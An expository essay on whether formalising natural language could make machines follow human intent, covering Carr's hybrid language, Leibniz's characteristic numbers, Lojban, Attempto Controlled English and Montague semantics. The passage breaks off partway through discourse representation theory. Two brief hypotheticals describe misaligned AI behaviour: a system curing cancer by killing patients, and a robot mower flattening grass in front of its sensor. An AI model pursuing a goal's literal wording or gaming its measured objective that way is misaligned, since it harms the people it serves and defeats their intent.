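# Formalising natural language as a way to make machines follow human intent

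## The proposal and the ideas it depends on

Formalisation means rewriting something said in ordinary language in a formal language, which has explicit rules that a machine can apply to determine which expressions are well formed and what each one means. Programming languages and the notation of logic are formal languages, unlike English and Mandarin. People have long wanted to formalise ordinary language. Leibniz hoped in the seventeenth century for a notation that would let people settle disputes by calculation, and since 1984 the Cyc project has been writing down everyday knowledge in logic for computers to use.

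The recent form of this hope concerns artificial intelligence. Its defenders observe that computers often do something other than what people wanted, and they blame the language of the request. Words have several meanings, sentences leave things out, and a machine that takes a sentence literally can go badly wrong. They argue that if a modern language were precisely defined, a machine could read each sentence in only one way, and that reading would match the speaker's intent. Intent here means what a person wants to happen, including conditions the person did not state or had not thought of.

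### Carr's hybrid language

Ash Carr's *Toward a Human Hybrid Language for Enhanced Human-Machine Communication* (2024), a post on the web forum LessWrong, treats the alignment problem as fundamentally a problem of communication. Alignment means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions and values. Carr gives the example of asking an AI system to find a cure for cancer. A system that took the request literally might conclude that the most efficient way to eliminate cancer is to kill the people who get it.

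Carr proposes a language that combines ordinary words, each with one agreed meaning, mathematical expressions for quantities, relations and conditions, and standard pictures, similar to hieroglyphs or icons, for complex ideas. The cancer request then becomes a row of signs. A magnifying glass stands for "find". The next sign is min(f(x)), with a picture of a diseased cell in place of x, which means that the system should minimise suffering from cancer. An arrow leads to a cross, for "cure", and the sign ⊂ links the cross to a human figure, for the people who should benefit. Carr expects a machine that follows the signs in order to arrive at medical research instead of the drastic option. Carr also expects the language to help people communicate with one another, for example through contracts without loopholes and treaties that all parties interpret the same way.

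The example doesn't define f, but the outcome depends heavily on its definition. If f adds up all the suffering that cancer causes, its lowest value is zero, and a world without people reaches it just as a world with a cure does. The cross and the human figure are presumably meant to exclude a world without people, but Carr gives no rule for how they limit the minimisation.

A commenter under the post objected that people lack a definition of "benefit humans", not a Unicode symbol for it. The commenter referred Carr to *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences that retells a complaint the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in 1976. AI programmers of the time would connect a node labelled HAPPINESS to a node labelled STATE-OF-MIND with an "is a" link, and believed that the program represented something about happiness. McDermott suggested replacing key labels with meaningless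 machine-generated names, such as G1073, and checking whether the programmer still admired the system. According to the essay, if every label were scrambled, a reader could not tell whether the network was about happiness, apples or hamburgers. The commenter advised Carr to read the essay with emojis in place of the capitalised words.

Carr agreed that "benefit humans" is hard to define but blamed existing languages. Culture and individual experience have shaped them so unevenly, Carr argued, that even people cannot agree on what "benefit" means, and nobody can expect a machine to do better. Carr argued that a language of precise symbols would force its users to be clear. Carr thinks the precise language comes first and that using it will produce the definitions, while the commenter thinks the definitions have to come first and that the choice of notation matters much less once people have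 them. Some critics go further and argue that the difficulty lies in the world itself, because an exact definition of "ethics" in any language would have to describe people, their societies, their goals and a great deal else.

### Three versions of the proposal

Making the language precise can mean at least three projects: agreeing on meanings for existing words, creating a new set of signs, or rewriting a single command. Carr's post contains a little of each.

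Complete formalisation would take an existing language and supply rules that give every sentence a meaning a machine can compute. Linguists and logicians would write these rules once, and everyone else would go on talking as before.

The new-language version instead asks people to learn a language designed so that each sentence has one reading, and to use it when they address machines. Most of Carr's post falls under this version. So does *Kamelo*, another forum proposal, for a constructed language that builds each word from layered categories of meaning and would serve as a bridge between people and AIs alongside natural languages. *Building A Unified AI-centric Language System* (2025) also calls for an unambiguous language, but mainly to save computation, since wordy natural languages make models process more text, and to reduce bias when several AI systems communicate. Hewitt, Geirhos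 and Kim (2025), in *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make the milder proposal of keeping the existing language and adding new words, some for precise human concepts that people want to teach machines and others for machine concepts that people need to learn. Unlike Carr, they start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, so even a word with a single agreed meaning among people might not carry over to machines.

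In request-by-request translation, people keep using ordinary language as they do now, and a person or a program rewrites each request as a specification, a formal statement of what a system must do or must not do. When a program does the rewriting, researchers call it autoformalisation. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2026), surveyed 81 papers and found much the same task in mathematics, logic, planning and knowledge representation, often under other names. They define it as translation from one domain of ordinary language, such as descriptions of two-player games, where the result has to match the original according to a stated criterion of equivalence. Because formal languages usually express less than informal ones, that criterion in practice protects only the aspects of meaning that matter for the task. Complete formalisation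 cannot limit itself to one domain or task, since it promises to handle whatever anyone says.

### What "imprecise" covers

Several different features of ordinary language go under the name of imprecision, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

An expression is ambiguous when its words or grammar give it two or more distinct meanings. "Bat", for example, can mean an animal or a thing for hitting balls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) notes that people often turn to formal languages to remove ambiguity, with brackets as the standard device. It also cautions that removing ambiguity does not guarantee understanding, and that ambiguous sentences often cause no confusion.

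A word is vague when it has borderline cases. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whether a man of 180 cm counts as tall has no absolute answer, although "tall" does not have two competing meanings, as "bat" does. A programmer can pick a cut-off, but this adds something the ordinary word did not contain.

An expression is context-dependent when what people say with it depends on who is speaking, when, where and to whom. "I am hungry" is about whoever says it, though the word "I" keeps the same meaning. To interpret the sentence, a machine needs to know who is speaking, which it cannot learn from a dictionary.

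An implicature is something a speaker conveys without literally saying it. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes John Stuart Mill's example from 1867: someone who hears "I saw some of your children today" may fairly infer that the speaker did not see them all. The words do not mean that, but the hearer reasons that a speaker who had seen all the children would most likely have said so. A speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradiction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with "Some athletes smoke" followed by "Indeed, all do". If a formalisation included "not all" in the meaning of "some", those two sentences would contradict each other.

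Background knowledge is what speakers assume their hearers already know and therefore leave unsaid. *The Limits of Expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) discusses the philosopher John Searle's example of a restaurant customer who says, "Bring me a steak with fried potatoes." The customer assumes that the waiter will not deliver the steak to the customer's house or encase it in concrete. The customer states neither assumption, yet a steak encased in concrete would not fulfil the order. The customer is speaking literally, so the gap between what is said and what is meant does not come from hints or figures of speech.

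Because understanding a sentence takes background knowledge, the proposal has to address whether a speaker could in principle put everything they mean into the sentence. Searle once held that whatever can be meant can be said, which he called the Principle of Expressibility. The linguist Jerrold Katz held a similar view and explained our reliance on context mainly as a way to keep sentences short. Recanati thinks Searle's own examples count against this strong form of the principle. Every utterance rests on an indefinite number of background assumptions, and when these change, so does what counts as obeying an order. In a world where shops sell lawns in strips, for example, cutting the grass might well involve slicing it. Any words the speaker adds to spell out an assumption depend on further assumptions about how to interpret those words.

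Searle denied that there was a conflict, and Recanati considers a weaker reading of the principle on which there is none. On that reading, a speaker can always replace a hint with a direct statement, but the direct statement still depends on background. A language that left nothing for the hearer to fill in would need the strong form of the principle. Translating one request at a time would not, because a specification for one task needs only the assumptions that bear on that task, though somebody still has to know which assumptions those are.

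### What a formal language is

On the account that Mensfelt and colleagues give, a formal language for reasoning has a syntax, a semantics and usually a set of inference rules. They take an example from predicate logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", in which "All squares have four sides" becomes:

∀x (Square(x) → FourSided(x))

In English, the formula means "for every x, if x is a square, then x has four sides." The syntax is the grammar, which allows this string of signs but not a scrambled one. The semantics gives the string its meaning. Each predicate, Square or FourSided, stands for a set of things, and the formula is true exactly when everything in the Square set is also in the FourSided set. Inference rules let a machine derive new formulas from old ones. For example, from this formula and another meaning that all four-sided things are shapes, it can derive that all squares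 are shapes. A theorem-proving program called Prover9 can verify this step.

McDermott's test applies here as well. If the predicates are renamed G1, G2 and G3, the derivation works exactly as before. The rules determine how the truth of the whole formula depends on what its predicates stand for, but the people who use the formula have to decide which objects belong in the Square set. That decision is easy for squares and much harder for "benefit".

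### From intent to behaviour

Four steps lie between what a person wants and what a machine does. Suppose a householder tells a robot mower to cut the grass.

The first step is putting intent into words. The householder wants a short lawn, intact flower beds and silence before breakfast, but says only three words and leaves the rest unstated.

Then a person or program translates the words into a formal expression, perhaps a condition that every patch of lawn be under four centimetres by evening. This gives "the grass" a boundary and "cut" a height, neither of which the householder specified. The translation is faithful if the formal expression means the same as the informal original. A planning example in Mensfelt and colleagues shows how much a translator may add. The English description says that an action flies an airplane from one airport to another and that the airplane will then be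 in the new location. The formal version also states that the airplane is no longer at the old airport. Human readers infer this, but a planning program without that line could treat the airplane as being in two places. Translators can test faithfulness by comparing the result with a reference version or asking an expert. Mensfelt and colleagues write that a fully formal check appears impossible even in principle, because the intended meaning of ordinary language is itself informal.

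Next, the formal expression has to become the machine's objective, what its software works towards. A planning program may take the formula directly as its goal. In other systems, engineers substitute something easier to measure, which for the mower might be a low reading on a height sensor. If the mower flattened the grass in front of its sensor, that would be specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way its author did not want.

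The last step is from objective to behaviour. A mower with exactly the right objective can still fail because it has a bad map or its wheels slip. An AI system that takes instructions in prose can also understand an instruction correctly and not act on it.

Complete formalisation is meant to repair the step from words to formal expression by having rules compute the expression, so that no translator has to guess. It would get closer to intent only if the rules also covered implicature and background knowledge. A new language would remove the translation altogether, since people would write the formal expression themselves. Carr also claims that the effort of writing precisely would make people clearer about what they want, which would help with the step from intent to words. Request-by-request translation works on the same step as complete formalisation. Mensfelt and colleagues would like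 translation systems to ask users about unclear terms and hidden assumptions, which would help with the step from intent to words too. A machine can also check behaviour against a specification, so this version has some relevance to the later steps. But in all three versions somebody still has to build a machine that adopts the formal expression as its objective and acts on it. Carr's account of the cancer command skips this step, going straight from the machine reading the signs to the machine pursuing the goal.

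## Languages designed to have one reading: Leibniz, Lojban and Attempto Controlled English

In 1668 John Wilkins, an English clergyman and a founder of the Royal Society, proposed a new, more precise language in *An Essay towards a Real Character, and a Philosophical Language*. It sorts everything people talk about into forty classes with many subdivisions, and the spelling of each word gives its place in this classification. "De" means element, "deb" means fire, the first element, and "deba" means flame. Anyone who knows the classification can work out an unfamiliar word from its letters, but has to accept Wilkins's view of the world, including his treatment of fire as an element.

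### Leibniz's arithmetic of concepts

Leibniz knew of such plans but thought his own was different, because he wanted signs that people could calculate with. Glashoff's *On Leibniz’ Characteristic Numbers* quotes his hope for characters that would express all our thoughts "as purely and clearly as arithmetic expresses numbers".

In the spring of 1679 Leibniz tried this on the four sentence forms of traditional logic: "every A is B", "some A is B", "some A is not B" and "no A is B". He gave each simple concept a prime number and each compound concept the product of its parts' numbers. In his example animal is 2 and rational is 3. A human is a rational animal, so human is 2 × 3 = 6. "Every A is B" is true when B's number divides A's without remainder. Every human is an animal because 2 divides 6, but not every animal is human, because 6 does not divide 2. The scheme also handles inference.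 If Greek were 30, every Greek would be human, since 6 divides 30. Every Greek would also be an animal, since 2 divides any number that 6 divides.

Leibniz had more trouble with "Some A is B". At first he counted it as true when either number divides the other. On that rule "some animals are rational" is false, because neither 2 (animal) nor 3 (rational) divides the other, although humans are rational animals. From his next paper on, he required only that the two numbers have a common multiple, which could stand for a kind of thing that is both A and B. For 2 and 3 this is 6, the number for human.

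But any two whole numbers have a common multiple. If human is 6 and stone is 35, then 6 × 35 = 210 stands for things that are both human and stone, which makes "some humans are stones" true and "no human is a stone" false. Every other sentence of the form "no A is B" is also false, whatever the numbers are, because the scheme has no way to make one concept exclude another.

Leibniz considered using negative numbers for negated terms, such as −6 for non-human, but rejected them because two negatives multiply to a positive. If animal is 2 and rational is 3, something that is neither would be (−2) × (−3) = 6, which is the number for human.

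Leibniz's final scheme gives each concept a pair of numbers with no common divisor except 1. "Every A is B" is true when each of B's numbers divides the corresponding number of A. In his example, wise is (20, 21) and pious is (10, 3), so every wise person is pious. "No A is B" is true when the first number of one concept and the second number of the other share a divisor greater than 1. If human is (6, 5) and stone is (5, 7), then "no human is a stone" is true because human's second number and stone's first number are both 5. Anything that was both human and stone would need two numbers divisible by 5, which the scheme does not allow.

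This works for traditional logic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, Jan Łukasiewicz showed in 1951 that the scheme validates exactly the syllogisms (arguments from two premises) that logicians commonly accept. It fails on negative concepts. Suppose we form non-stone by swapping the numbers for stone, which gives (7, 5). Then "every human is a non-stone" is false, because 7 does not divide 6, even though "no human is a stone" is true. Leibniz's last manuscript on the subject breaks off at an example of this kind. Glashoff thinks this may be why Leibniz gave up, but nobody knows.

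More basically, Leibniz never explained how to find the numbers. In the example with the stone, somebody had to know that humans are not stones before choosing the 5. Glashoff asks whether an algorithm could compute suitable numbers for any consistent set of sentences, but even then people would have to supply the sentences. Leibniz apparently hoped that people would one day discover the true numbers of all concepts, so that arithmetic could settle whether any sentence is true, but the method in his 1679 papers only tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Glashoff considers the larger plan unrealisable, although the software designer Stephen Wolfram has revived it with program code in place of numbers.

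### Lojban

Lojban's designers worked on grammar and did little to analyse concepts. Its predecessor was Loglan, which James Cooke Brown began in 1955 to test whether the language people speak shapes how they think. The Logical Language Group started Lojban in 1987 and published its grammar in 1997 as *The Complete Lojban Language*.

A listener can divide Lojban speech into words in only one way, because different kinds of word have different shapes. Names end in a consonant, for instance, and root words in a vowel. The sentences follow predicate logic. Each root word has numbered places, and the order of the phrases determines which place each one fills. The word *klama* has five places: someone who goes, a destination, an origin, a route and a means of transport. Certain small words act as spoken brackets, and speakers may leave out a closing bracket only where the grammar makes its position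 clear. The designers wrote the grammar as formal rules like those that define programming languages, so a program can find the one structure of any correct text.

The English phrase "little girls' school" can mean a school for little girls or a little school for girls. Lojban always groups the first two words of *cmalu nixli ckule*, literally "small girl school", so the phrase means a school for small girls. A speaker who means a small school for girls says *cmalu nixli bo ckule*, where *bo* joins the last two words.

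Lojban's grammar does not specify how the words in a *tanru*, a compound made of a modifier followed by a main word, relate to each other. *Gerku zdani*, "dog house", is some kind of house, but it might be a house for a dog, a house shaped like a dog or a house with a dog painted on the door. The listener has to guess from context, as an English speaker would. This looseness lets people coin phrases for things that no dictionary lists. Someone who wants to be exact can say *zdani be lo gerku*, which marks the dog as the occupant of the house. Lojban allows this precision but does not require it. *Mi klama* is a complete sentence that means only that the speaker goes somewhere, from somewhere, at some time.

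### Attempto Controlled English

People need to learn much less to use Attempto Controlled English (ACE). It is a controlled natural language, one that restricts the grammar and vocabulary of an ordinary language. Researchers at the University of Zurich first presented it in 1996 as a language for software specifications. The project behind it, Attempto (2008), describes ACE as first-order logic (another name for predicate logic) with an English syntax.

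A program translates each ACE text into logic. Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn (2009), in *Discourse Representation Structures for ACE 6.5*, set out the resulting structures through a long series of examples. Where English would allow several translations, fixed rules choose one. Take the sentence "A customer inserts a card with a code." Most English readers will assume that the card has the code. But "with a code" could also belong to the inserting, as "with tweezers" would. Under Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules*, a prepositional phrase always modifies the verb. In simplified notation, the translation is:

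∃c ∃k ∃d ∃e (customer(c) ∧ card(k) ∧ code(d) ∧ insert(e, c, k) ∧ with(e, d))

There is a customer c, a card k, a code d and an event e. In the event, the customer inserts the card, and the event is "with" the code. The other reading would end in with(k, d), connecting the code to the card. To get that reading, the writer must write "A customer inserts a card that has a code", because ACE attaches a "that" clause to the noun just before it.

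The original sentence now has one reading, but probably not the one its writer wanted. People who know the rule can predict the program's choice, but anyone else gets the wrong formula without an error message, because the sentence is valid ACE. The parser can print a paraphrase of its reading, but the writer still has to notice that it differs from what they meant.

Several other rules can mislead an English speaker. "A cat is an animal" means that there is a cat that is an animal, and a writer who means all cats has to write "every cat". "John believes that Mary is tired and she sleeps" states as a fact that Mary sleeps. To make her sleeping part of what John believes, the writer has to repeat "that" after "and". The rules also ignore much of the context. "John goes to the bank" introduces a new bank if the text has not mentioned one, even if the writer had a particular bank in mind.

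### What precision costs

*A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) catalogues 100 controlled versions of English dating from 1930 onwards and rates each from 1 to 5 on four scales. Precision is how fully a reader can get the meaning from the text alone. Expressiveness is the range of things people can state in the language, and naturalness is how close it is to ordinary English for a reader. Simplicity depends on the length of an exact and complete description of the language, which is a single page for a language that scores 5. Kuhn holds that nobody can yet write such a description for full English, although logicians have formalised parts of it.

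| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Simplified Technical English (aerospace manuals) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Formalized-English | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sowa's syllogisms | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Sowa's syllogisms are essentially the four sentence forms that Leibniz turned into arithmetic. They are precise, natural and very simple, but can express almost nothing. ACE does not get the top score for precision because many inferences, such as those involving plurals or words like "must", need background axioms that its rules do not supply.

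Across the 100 languages, precision rises with simplicity (rank correlation 0.90) and falls with naturalness (−0.67) and expressiveness (−0.66). More expressive languages also tend to be less simple (−0.82). Every language that scores 5 for expressiveness, meaning that people can say anything in it that they could say to one another, scores only 1 or 2 for precision, which is too low for a machine to interpret texts reliably. Formalized-English comes closest to combining expressiveness with precision, but its more complex sentences fill up with variables, quotation marks and abbreviations such as "chrc".

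Kuhn assigned the ratings himself, sometimes as a best guess, and gave a little-used academic language the same weight as an industrial standard. The correlations describe what designers have built so far. They don't prove that no language could score 5 on everything, though Kuhn does think such a language is practically impossible. For the argument about human intent, the definition of precision matters more than the correlations. Kuhn deliberately leaves out how symbols connect to things in the world, because he considers this a problem for all languages, so a language could score 5 for precision and still leave "benefit" undefined.

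### How well people read and write these languages

Kuhn lists studies of how easy the software is to use for eight logic-based controlled languages, all with favourable results, but studies of whether people understand the sentences for only three. *How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages* (2009) describes a method for testing understanding, in which people look at a diagram of a miniature world and decide which of several statements about it are true. *A Brief State of the Art for Ontology Authoring* (2014) describes a comparison of this type, in which readers understood ACE better than a simplified form of Manchester OWL syntax, a notation for describing kinds of things with expressions like "Pizza and not (hasTopping some FishTopping)". Kuhn adds that readers were also faster with ACE, but reports mixed results for Rabbit, another controlled English. *How Controlled English can Improve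 Semantic Wikis* (2009) reports that untrained people understood ACE sentences very well within a very short time. Kuhn and others who worked on ACE produced much of this evidence, so independent tests would carry more weight.

A good score in such a test means that readers understood a sentence's official meaning. Someone instructing a machine has the reverse task of finding a sentence whose official meaning is what they want. *How Easy is it to Learn a Controlled Natural Language* (2014) studied writing, with only six participants, four of them novices. In ten-minute sessions, they wrote about acids in a controlled English that a program could turn into a formal version. All but one managed a simple description, although the results were "sometimes not ideal". The researchers chose not to treat any one way of describing acids as correct, so the study did not measure how often the formal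 version differed from what a writer meant.

Some designers have changed how people write instead. In Drafter-II, a system Kuhn describes, the user starts from a stub such as "Schedule this event by applying this method" and chooses what goes in each gap. A finished sentence may still be ambiguous on paper, but the program records the user's choices, which determine the reading the user built.

### The case for narrow domains

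Defenders of controlled languages can point to decades of industrial use. Two studies of the controlled English used in aerospace manuals found that it significantly improved comprehension, especially for complex texts and non-native speakers, though a third found no significant effect. At the engine maker Perkins, people corrected machine-assisted translations three or four times faster when the original was written in the company's controlled English.

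Ford's Standard Language, in development since 1990, is closer to a way of giving orders to a machine. Engineers write assembly instructions in it, such as "APPLY GREASE TO RUBBER O-RING AND CORE OPENING", and a program works out which parts the job needs and how long it will take. Kuhn gives the language only 3 for precision, meaning that a program needs background knowledge, rules of thumb or answers from the user to interpret a sentence. That is good enough for Ford because a car plant has a limited set of parts and actions, and the system's builders can supply the background in advance.

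Designing a language to have one reading takes a lot of work, even for a single industry. In 1971 the machinery maker Caterpillar introduced an English of 800 to 1,000 words with one defined meaning each, so that "right" could only mean the opposite of "left". Many definitions were still broad, and readers had to work out the exact sense from context. Caterpillar abandoned the language in 1982, partly because it could not get its writers to follow the rules. The replacement, which it began developing in 1991, has about 70,000 terms with narrower meanings and software that enforces the rules. When a word remains ambiguous, the software lets the author, who knows what the sentence is for, choose the meaning.

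These successes depend on designers knowing beforehand roughly what people will need to say. The makers of a general-purpose AI system cannot predict this, since people may ask it for anything from a shopping list to a cure for cancer. The US Federal Aviation Administration has defined more than 300 fixed sentence patterns for air traffic control, one of the most regulated uses of language, but even there controllers can use ordinary English when no pattern fits.

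## Montague's treatment of English as a formal language

Attempto Controlled English restricts English so that a program can translate it into logic. Richard Montague, a logician at the University of California, Los Angeles, came to believe that such restrictions were unnecessary, because logicians could give ordinary English rules of meaning as exact as those of their own notations. If he was right, they could formalise English completely by working out its rules.

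Montague was sceptical at first. In a 1964 textbook, he and his colleague Donald Kalish wrote that a systematic study of the "logic of ordinary English" would be "either extremely laborious or impossible". Caponigro's *Richard Montague’s Turn Towards Natural Language* (2026) traces his change of mind to a seminar he taught in Amsterdam in early 1966, on recent books by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Quine had connected English grammar with logic, though informally, and Chomsky had treated grammar as a formal system but had little to offer on meaning. Montague seems to have thought he could do better than both. In August 1967 he told a symposium that he and his student Hans Kamp had treated parts of English as precisely as predicate logic. He set out the theory in three papers, the last of which, *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English* (1973),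 appeared two years after his death.

In *Universal grammar* (1970), Montague wrote that there is "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians". He meant that one mathematical theory could cover both. He did not want to improve English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) contrasts him with earlier philosophers such as Bertrand Russell, who thought the grammar of ordinary sentences hides their logical structure and used logic to correct it.

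### How the parts of a sentence combine

Montague held that the basic aim of semantics was to define when a sentence is true and when one sentence entails another. He took his method from logic, which evaluates sentences in models. A model is a made-up universe with a set of individuals and, for each word, the individuals it applies to. Sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every model where A is true.

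Montague's rules follow the principle of compositionality: the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Each rule of grammar has a matching rule of meaning. In a simple case, "walk" stands for the set of individuals who walk and "sing" for the set of those who sing. When the grammar joins the verbs into "walk and sing", the matching rule gives the set of individuals who do both. "John walks and sings" is true if John is one of them. He is then in the set of walkers, so the sentence entails "John walks", and a machine can work this out without any information about walking.

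Phrases like "every man" are harder, because they appear in the same places as names but do not name anyone. The philosopher David Lewis ridiculed the idea that "every pig" stands for a universal pig by asking what colour such a pig would be. Montague made both names and phrases like "every man" stand for sets of properties. "John" stands for the set of John's properties, and "every man" for the set of properties that every man has. "Every man is singing" is true if singing belongs to that second set.

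### Two formulas for "every man loves a woman"

Montague wrote these meanings as lambda terms, which are names for functions. The term λx (x + 2) is the function that adds two to a number. To apply it to 5, we delete the λx and put 5 in place of x, which gives 5 + 2. Barbara Partee, the linguist who did most to bring Montague's work to her field, later said that lambdas had changed her life.

*PTQ Revisited* (2010), a course handout on a slightly modified version of the 1973 grammar, derives "every man loves a woman" step by step. Without its symbols for possible worlds and times, and with some variables renamed, the dictionary entries are:

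every: λP λQ ∀x (P(x) → Q(x))

a: λP λQ ∃y (P(y) ∧ Q(y))

love: λR λu R(λz love(u, z))

P and Q stand for properties, and R stands for the meaning of a whole phrase such as "a woman". The formula love(u, z) means that u loves z. The entries for "man" and "woman" are just the symbols man and woman.

The most direct derivation combines neighbouring words.

1. "A woman" puts woman in place of P in the entry for "a". The result is λQ ∃y (woman(y) ∧ Q(y)), which is true of any property that at least one woman has.
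2. "Loves a woman" puts that result in place of R in the entry for "love". After simplification this gives λu ∃y (woman(y) ∧ love(u, y)), the property of loving at least one woman.
3. "Every man" is λQ ∀x (man(x) → Q(x)), which is true of any property that every man has.
4. The whole sentence puts the property of loving at least one woman in place of Q:

∀x (man(x) → ∃y (woman(y) ∧ love(x, y)))

"Every man loves a woman" can mean that each man loves some woman, possibly not the same one. It can also mean that there is one woman whom every man loves. To get the second reading, the grammar starts from "every man loves him₀", where "him₀" is a placeholder that never appears in finished English.

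1. "Loves him₀" is λu love(u, v), the property of loving v, where v is whoever the placeholder turns out to stand for.
2. "Every man loves him₀" is ∀x (man(x) → love(x, v)).
3. A further rule puts λv in front, which gives λv ∀x (man(x) → love(x, v)), the property of being someone whom every man loves.
4. The same rule puts this property in place of Q in the meaning of "a woman":

∃y (woman(y) ∧ ∀x (man(x) → love(x, y)))

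The rule also replaces "him₀" with "a woman", so the wording is the same as before. The formulas differ only in which quantifier (∀, "every", or ∃, "some") contains the other, which logicians call a difference of scope. If Adam loves only Clara, Ben loves only Dora, and there are no other men, then every man loves some woman but no woman is loved by both men.

The grammar has no rule for choosing between these formulas. Montague defines the truth of an ambiguous sentence only relative to one analysis of it, and *PTQ Revisited* gives each phrase a set of meanings rather than one. Linguists want this result because English speakers can understand the sentence either way, and a correct theory of English has to account for both readings. Getting a machine to settle on one reading requires something beyond the grammar.

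Many researchers disliked the artificial "him₀" and found other ways to derive the two readings, for example by keeping the meaning of "a woman" in a store until it is needed. Others, to reduce the ambiguity, suggested that a grammar could produce only the weaker reading, with a possibly different woman for each man, since it is true whenever the stronger one is. But in some sentences, such as "Every woman loves one man" with "one" meaning exactly one, neither reading is weaker. Suppose the only women are Clara, who loves Adam and Ben, and Dora, who loves only Adam. Then there is exactly one man whom every woman loves, but it is false that every woman loves exactly one man. If Clara instead loved only Ben, each woman would love exactly one man, but there would be no man whom both love.

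Montague's method can still reveal differences in meaning that a sentence's grammar hides. "John finds a unicorn" entails that a unicorn exists, but "John seeks a unicorn" does not, although the two sentences have the same structure. Montague treated seeking as a relation between John and the meaning of "a unicorn", so John can seek one even if none exist. The placeholder rule supplies the other reading, on which there is a particular unicorn that John seeks. Similarly, someone looking for a doctor may want any doctor or one particular doctor, and Montague's grammar has a formula for each.

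Later work in this tradition also predicted which sentences are acceptable English. For example, English speakers accept "No man ever walks" but not "Some man ever walks". In 1980 William Ladusaw proposed that words like "ever" need a setting where a claim about a larger group implies the same claim about a smaller one, as "No man walks" implies "No father walks". Linguists have since refined the rule, but it helped explain a pattern that grammarians had not managed to describe using sentence structure alone.

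### Choosing among the readings

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". English speakers understand them differently:

∃x (king(x) ∧ ∀y (Swede(y) → has(y, x)))

∀y (Swede(y) → ∃x (mother(x) ∧ has(y, x)))

"Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, so Montague's rules would give each sentence two kinds of formula, one in which all Swedes share the same king or mother and one in which they may have different ones. Lenat and Marcus point out that people without any training in logic pick the shared reading for "king" and the other for "mother" because of what they know about monarchies and families. Lenat's Cyc project set out to write down this sort of knowledge.

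A machine with this knowledge could work out that no woman is the mother of every Swede. It could then reject that reading if it also assumed that the speaker was trying to say something true. Requests are harder, because they usually describe something that is not yet the case. If a director tells a scheduling program that every team needs a manager, she may want one manager for all the teams or one for each. Both are possible, and the program cannot tell from general facts about companies which she wants.

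Prepositional phrases add a different kind of ambiguity, because each may modify the verb or one of several nouns. Kenneth Church and Ramesh Patil showed in 1982 how fast the number of readings grows. The Attempto example "A customer inserts a card with a code" has two readings, and adding "on a sticker" gives it five. If "with a code" modifies "card", then "on a sticker" can modify "inserts", "card" or "code". If "with a code" modifies "inserts", then "on a sticker" can modify only "inserts" or "code", since English grammar does not normally let the phrases cross. A third phrase raises the total to 14 and a fourth to 42.

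The grammar in *PTQ Revisited* avoids the problem because it lets prepositional phrases modify only verb phrases, much as in Attempto Controlled English. But it therefore cannot produce the natural reading of "a card with a code". A grammar of everyday English would have to allow all 42 structures, even though most of them make little sense.

A program could ask the writer which reading they meant, as Caterpillar's software does with ambiguous words. Four questions, each asking what one phrase modifies, would settle the structure, so the program would not need to show 42 formulas. Montague's approach helps by making the alternatives explicit. But the writer still has to answer the questions, and long instructions would need many of them unless the program could guess most of the answers.

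### Who is speaking, and when

An exact grammar also has to account for sentences that express different things on different occasions. In 1970, Montague handled this by defining a meaning as a function of a possible world and a context of use. In his example, if Jones says "I am hungry" to Smith, this entails "thou art hungry" when Smith says it to Jones on the same occasion. If "I" and "thou" are the only words in a language that depend on context, the context can be just the speaker and the person addressed.

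David Kaplan, a philosopher at the same university, developed the idea in *Demonstratives* (1989). He distinguished two things that people call meaning, character and content. The character of "I" is the fixed rule that it refers to whoever is speaking. Its content on a given occasion is that speaker. When Jones says "I am hungry now" at noon, the content is that Jones is hungry at noon.

Kaplan's distinction between character and content explains a puzzle about "I am here now". Anyone who says it normally speaks truly, because the speaker is at the place and time of speaking. Yet if Jones says it at noon, what he says could have been false, since he might have gone somewhere else that day. The sentence's character makes it true in every ordinary context, but its content when Jones says it, that he is in a particular place at noon, is true in some possible worlds and false in others.

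Exact rules can handle context dependence, but in Kaplan's account they work only after someone has supplied the context. Suppose a manager writes "Send me the figures tomorrow" on Monday and a colleague forwards the message to a program on Tuesday. The program has to take "me" to mean the manager and count "tomorrow" from Monday, and it might learn the sender and date from the message header. The word "here" would be harder, because it can mean a room or a country, and no header records how large an area the writer had in mind.

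### Pronouns and the farmer's donkey

Montague's rules also took one sentence at a time, while pronouns often refer back to earlier sentences. Even within a sentence, they can defeat a straightforward translation. In "Every farmer who owns a donkey beats it", the usual rule for "a" gives:

∀x ((farmer(x) ∧ ∃y (donkey(y) ∧ own(x, y))) → beat(x, y))

The brackets after ∃y close before beat(x, y), so the final y has no connection with the donkey. Moving the quantifier to the front connects them but changes the meaning:

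∃y (donkey(y) ∧ ∀x ((farmer(x) ∧ own(x, y)) → beat(x, y)))

This would be true if there were one donkey whose owners beat it, even if all other donkeys lived in peace. The formula people usually expect is:

∀x ∀y ((farmer(x) ∧ donkey(y) ∧ own(x, y)) → beat(x, y))

The standard first-order translation of "Every farmer who owns a donkey beats it" uses ∀ for the donkey, whereas "a" corresponds to ∃ in a sentence like "A farmer owns a donkey". A special rule could translate "a" as ∀ in the first sentence, but then "a" would no longer have a single meaning.

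Kamp, Montague's former student, published a solution in 1981, and Irene Heim independently proposed a closely related one in 1982. Both gave up the idea that "a donkey" contains a quantifier. In Kamp's discourse representation theory, a reader builds up a structure that lists individuals and conditions on them. "A farmer owns a donkey" produces:

[x, y : farmer(x), donkey(y), own(x, y)]

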